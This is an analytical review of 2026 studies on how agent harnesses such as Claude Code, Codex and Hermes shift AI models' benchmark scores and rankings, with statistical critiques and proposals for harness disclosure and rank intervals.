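*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 67 workplace tasks in ten languages, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. Scripts give credit for each correct part of the output. Every model ran in Claude Code, OpenClaw, Hermes and Codex, with 30 minutes per task. The table shows the average percentage of credit, with the model's rank in that harness in brackets.

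| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3 (1) | 77.8 (5) | 80.5 (3) | 69.8 (6) |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.5 (2) | 85.3 (1) | 82.3 (2) | 88.7 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5 (3) | 79.4 (2) | 83.7 (1) | 80.8 (2) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 80.1 (4) | 78.2 (4) | 74.2 (7) | 76.6 (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.7 (5) | 70.9 (6) | 80.0 (4) | 61.2 (8) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.6 (6) | 70.8 (7) | 75.8 (6) | 79.7 (3) |
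| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 79.3 (7) | 67.3 (8) | 72.7 (8) | 68.2 (7) |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.5 (8) | 78.3 (3) | 79.0 (5) | 78.1 (4) |

Opus 4.8 falls from first in Claude Code to sixth in Codex. GLM-5.1's score changes by less than a point, but its rank moves between third and eighth because the scores of nearby models change. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 stay in the top three throughout.

Averaged over the four harnesses, GLM-5.2 leads Opus 4.8 by 5.4 points. In Claude Code, the interaction between model and harness shifts the gap 12.2 points towards Opus, which leads by 6.8. In Codex, the interaction shifts the gap 13.6 points towards GLM-5.2, whose lead grows to 18.9.

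The published scores have no confidence intervals, and each is the best of up to three runs, which favors models whose results vary a lot. If task scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, each average has a standard error of about 3.7. Opus's lead in Claude Code could then easily be due to chance, but its 19-point deficit in Codex would be hard to explain by chance. The top place in Hermes is also doubtful, because another table in the paper gives GPT-5.5 a score of 81.9 there instead of 83.7, which would put GLM-5.2 first.

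### Compliance with banking rules

The harness may also change which model looks safest. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, put four open-weight models in a simulated bank and checked whether they followed the bank's conduct rules, such as a 14-day limit on withdrawing from a loan. Each model handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses. In one, the model had to search a manual for the bank's rules. In another, the full manual was in the prompt, and a second copy of the model reviewed each action before the harness carried it out. The table gives the number of cases each model handled correctly in these two harnesses.

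| Model | With a reviewer | With rules by search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 146 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 145 | 140 |
| Gemma-4-31b | 144 | 140 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 140 | 137 |

Qwen falls from first to last. Its drop of 18 cases is statistically significant, but its first place with the reviewer depends on a single case. The intervals of neighbouring models overlap, and Huyut treats the rank changes as a warning against relying on one harness, not as a precise order. The test for interaction across all five harnesses gave *p* = 0.07, which is suggestive at best.

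Even that may overstate the evidence. The 156 cases are 39 situations, each in four versions that vary the wording or make the customer impatient. If a model that miscounts the days in one version tends to miscount them in the others, the cases provide less evidence than 156 independent ones would.

### Comparisons in which the order held

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found no reversals on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. They ran Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code three times per task in Claude Code, in each model's native harness and in OpenCode. Opus finished first, GPT-5.5 second and Kimi third in all three settings, whether scored by the average of the three runs or by the best run.

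Opus had only two distinct settings because its native harness is Claude Code. It averaged 73.9 out of 100 there, against 66.3 for GPT-5.5, and the most GPT-5.5 gained from another harness was 1.9 points. Kimi gained more, up to 5.5 points, but not enough to pass GPT-5.5. Ranking the models by their best runs is a somewhat harder test, because Opus led GPT-5.5 by only 1.8 points on that measure in Claude Code.

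The order also held in Arjmandi's experiment on 80 coding tasks. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 55.6 per cent to 48.8 in the native harnesses and by 54.4 to 50.0 in deepagents.

These results are compatible with the reversals, because two models are more likely to change order when their average scores are close. Suppose the gap between two models varies across harnesses with a standard deviation of four points. An average lead of two points would then reverse in about 31 per cent of harnesses, but a lead of ten points would reverse in fewer than 1 per cent. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which ranks five models by how well they improve another agent's harness, similarly found that ranks differed between OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent mostly among the middle models.

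Unequal gains can also narrow the gap between models without changing their order. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared more complex harnesses with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and found that stronger models generally gained less from them, though this pattern was less regular for DeepSeek's models than for Qwen's. A weaker model passes a stronger one only if the difference in their gains exceeds the original gap. *Harness-Bench* found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses under a lenient pass mark (a correlation of −0.73 between average score and variation), but not when a pass required full credit (+0.16).

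### The rank correlation of −0.05

Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, reports results from ten coding harnesses on SWE-bench Pro. GLM-5.2 scored between 23.2 and 52.4 per cent depending on the harness, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B between 15.2 and 36.0. The rank correlation between the two models' harness rankings was −0.05, so a harness's rank with one model barely predicted its rank with the other. A machine-written summary of the article on the news site ClawBeat presents this as evidence that the harness can completely reshuffle model rankings, but the correlation compares rankings of harnesses, not models. The summary doesn't name the study behind the figure, so it is best treated as second-hand.

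Even if the reported rank correlation is correct, it does not show that changing the harness reorders the models. Suppose model A scores 50, 45 and 40 per cent in three harnesses and model B scores 20, 25 and 30 per cent in the same three. The best harness for A is the worst for B, and the rank correlation between their scores is −1, but A wins by at least ten points in every harness.

A correlation from only ten harnesses is also imprecise. A measured value of −0.05 is compatible with true values from about −0.65 to 0.6, so harnesses that work well for one model might also tend to work well for the other.

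Other studies differ on whether the best harness depends on the model. In Liu and Han's tests on 45 hard tasks, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode each came first with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with a seventh. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses on three models, and Hermes Agent had the highest score with all three. The lower places were less stable, and a harness called nanobot trailed Hermes Agent by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but by only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These results are useful for choosing a harness for a model one already has, but are of little help in choosing the model.

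### The case against undisclosed harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, for frontier models of comparable ability, the harness often affects scores on long tasks at least as much as the model does. They conclude that comparisons between models are invalid unless the evaluator discloses the harness.

Zhang and colleagues argue, partly on theoretical grounds, that steady progress and recovery from errors are properties of the harness alone, because a model gets only the text that the harness selects, retains nothing between calls, and can react to an error only if the harness reports it. These premises are correct, but the conclusion is too strong because the model still chooses each action. A model that reruns the tests after every edit can recover from a mistake even in a very plain harness.

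On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0 and 45.9 per cent under Scale AI's standard harness, a range of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9 to 55.4 per cent when run in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points. The harness thus appears to matter about twice as much as the choice among these models.

Zhang and colleagues took these figures from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. A copy of Morph's page at Wombatech credits the standard-harness scores to SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboard, and gives errors of about ±3.5 points, so first and sixth place are only just distinguishable. According to Future AGI, which sells evaluation software, Opus 4.5's score of 45.89 per cent comes from Scale AI's run in SWE-agent. Scale AI now runs newer models in mini-SWE-agent, so even this standardised leaderboard includes scores from different harnesses.

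The 55.4 per cent is more doubtful. Future AGI reports that Augment Code, which makes the coding agent Auggie, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Cursor and Auggie and got between 49.75 and 51.80 per cent. CAIS got 51.4 per cent in Terminus 2. On these figures, Opus 4.5 gains four to six points over Scale AI's run, about the same as the range among the six models.

Zhang and colleagues also report that adding WarpGrep, Morph's search subagent, reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They say it added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. If both models had the subagent, their gains would differ by at most 0.1 points, which is less than one task out of 731. A meaningful reversal would therefore require giving the subagent to only one of them. That would show that WarpGrep helps, but it would not be evidence that it helps one model more than the other.

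### Their controlled experiment

Zhang and colleagues also ran three models in three harnesses of their own on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. The minimal harness had no compaction, retries or checks. The improved one added compaction, simpler tools and retries. The full one also checked the model's work and could roll back to an earlier state.

| Score (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full |
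|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

They calculated the variance of each model's scores across harnesses, which averages 18.48, and the variance of scores across models within each harness, which averages 2.37. The first average is 7.8 times the second. They also made nine comparisons, each of two models under two harnesses, and in six of them the models' order reversed when the harness changed.

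In the formula at the start of this section, the harness effect bⱼ accounts for about 88 per cent of the variance between the nine scores. It shifts all three models' scores equally, so it cannot reorder them. The interaction accounts for a little under 10 per cent, and average differences between models account for 3 per cent. The ratio of 7.8 shows that better harnesses raised scores a lot, but it is poor evidence about rankings because most of the variance in its numerator cancels out in a comparison of two models in the same harness.

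The choice of models and harnesses also favoured a high ratio. Zhang and colleagues chose three models within a point of each other on another leaderboard, and built the harnesses to differ in the ways they expected to matter. They say the ratio isn't universal. Dan and colleagues, using existing harnesses and models further apart, found that the model explained nine times as much of the variance as the harness. Zhang and colleagues could reply that those models weren't comparable, but they concede they have no firm test of comparability, which makes their claim hard to refute.

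Six reversals in nine comparisons is the maximum possible, because with three harnesses a pair of models can switch order in at most two of the three harness comparisons. But three equally good models whose scores differed only by chance would reach this maximum about 47 per cent of the time. The gaps between models in the table range from 0.5 to 5 points. If two models had different outcomes on a fifth of tasks, a single run of 100 tasks would give the gap between them a standard error of about 4.5 points, which the second run reduces somewhat.

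No score changed by more than one task between repeated runs. This suggests that the reversals might recur on these 100 tasks, though probably not on others. Such close agreement is surprising, because Liu and Han found that 13 per cent of outcomes on their hard tasks changed in a rerun, which would typically shift a total out of 100 by three or four.

### Disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose a *Harness Card* with seven parts. The weaknesses in the evidence don't undermine this proposal, since the large reversals on Terminal-Bench already show that readers need to know which harness was used.

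| Part | Examples of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, step and time limits |
| Tools | List of tools, their descriptions, error messages |
| Context | Token cap, compaction, memory |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping rule, retries |
| Observability | Logs and transcripts |
| Verification | Output checks, tests, self-checking |
| Governance | Permissions, human approval |

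The card for their full harness, for example, lists limits of 50 steps, 120 seconds per step and 32,000 tokens of context. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* makes a similar recommendation and adds token use and latency, since harnesses with similar pass rates can differ greatly in both.

A card takes almost no effort to publish, and it lets readers see that two scores came from different conditions, but not how much the difference matters. If one harness compacts at 32,000 tokens and another at 200,000, a reader cannot calculate from the cards which model benefits. Commercial harnesses also change often, so an evaluator should give exact versions, as *Beyond Final Scores* does for Claude Code (2.1.152) and Codex CLI (0.142.4). If the developer keeps some of the prompts private, an outside evaluator may be able to disclose only a version number.

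### Running several harnesses

Measuring the interaction between model and harness requires testing at least two models in at least two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues recommend this two-by-two grid as a minimum, with the same tasks, settings and grader throughout. They also recommend reporting how many times the models' order reverses and how large the interaction is relative to the noise.

This is much more expensive than disclosure. The change in the gap between two models from one harness to another combines the errors of four scores, twice as many as the gap within one harness. Detecting a change of a given size therefore takes about twice as many runs of each model-harness pairing as detecting a gap of that size. There are also twice as many pairings, so the total number of runs is about four times as large. In *Beyond Final Scores*, one run of Opus 4.7 cost about $90 per task at list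 prices without caching discounts. At that rate, testing this model in one more harness, with three runs of each of 36 tasks, would cost about $9,700.

An evaluator who can pay for several harnesses still has to decide how to combine the scores. In Li and colleagues' PolyWorkBench grid, Opus 4.8 comes first if each model gets its best harness, but averaging over the four harnesses puts GLM-5.2 first, GPT-5.5 second and Opus third. Using the best score suits a buyer who can choose the harness, although the highest of four scores also reflects some luck. The average is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know which harness they will use, provided that the four are typical of the ones they might choose.

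### Ranks with intervals

An evaluator can estimate how secure a rank is by recalculating the ranking on bootstrap samples, like those METR uses for its time horizons. If a model finishes between second and sixth in 95 per cent of them, the leaderboard can print "2–6" instead of a single place. If the stated errors on the July Terminal-Bench board are treated as standard errors, the chance that GPT-5.5 is really ahead of Fable 5 is about 54 per cent in the native harnesses and 25 per cent in Terminus 2. The switch in their order is therefore weak evidence that the harness changed which model is better.

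Grouping models into tiers is a simpler alternative. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 submissions to SWE-bench leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two entries each solved 396 of 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 and failed the same 51, so only 164 tasks could separate them. Tests against the leading entries divided the leaderboard into three tiers, or two after a correction for multiple comparisons. Entries in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, because the benchmark may have too few tasks to show a difference.

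Intervals and tiers from one harness account for chance in the selection of tasks, but not for the choice of harness. Opus 4.8 could have a narrow interval around first place in Claude Code and another around sixth in Codex. An evaluator with results from both should report both ranks, each with its own interval, because pooling them into one wide range would hide that the harness caused most of the spread.
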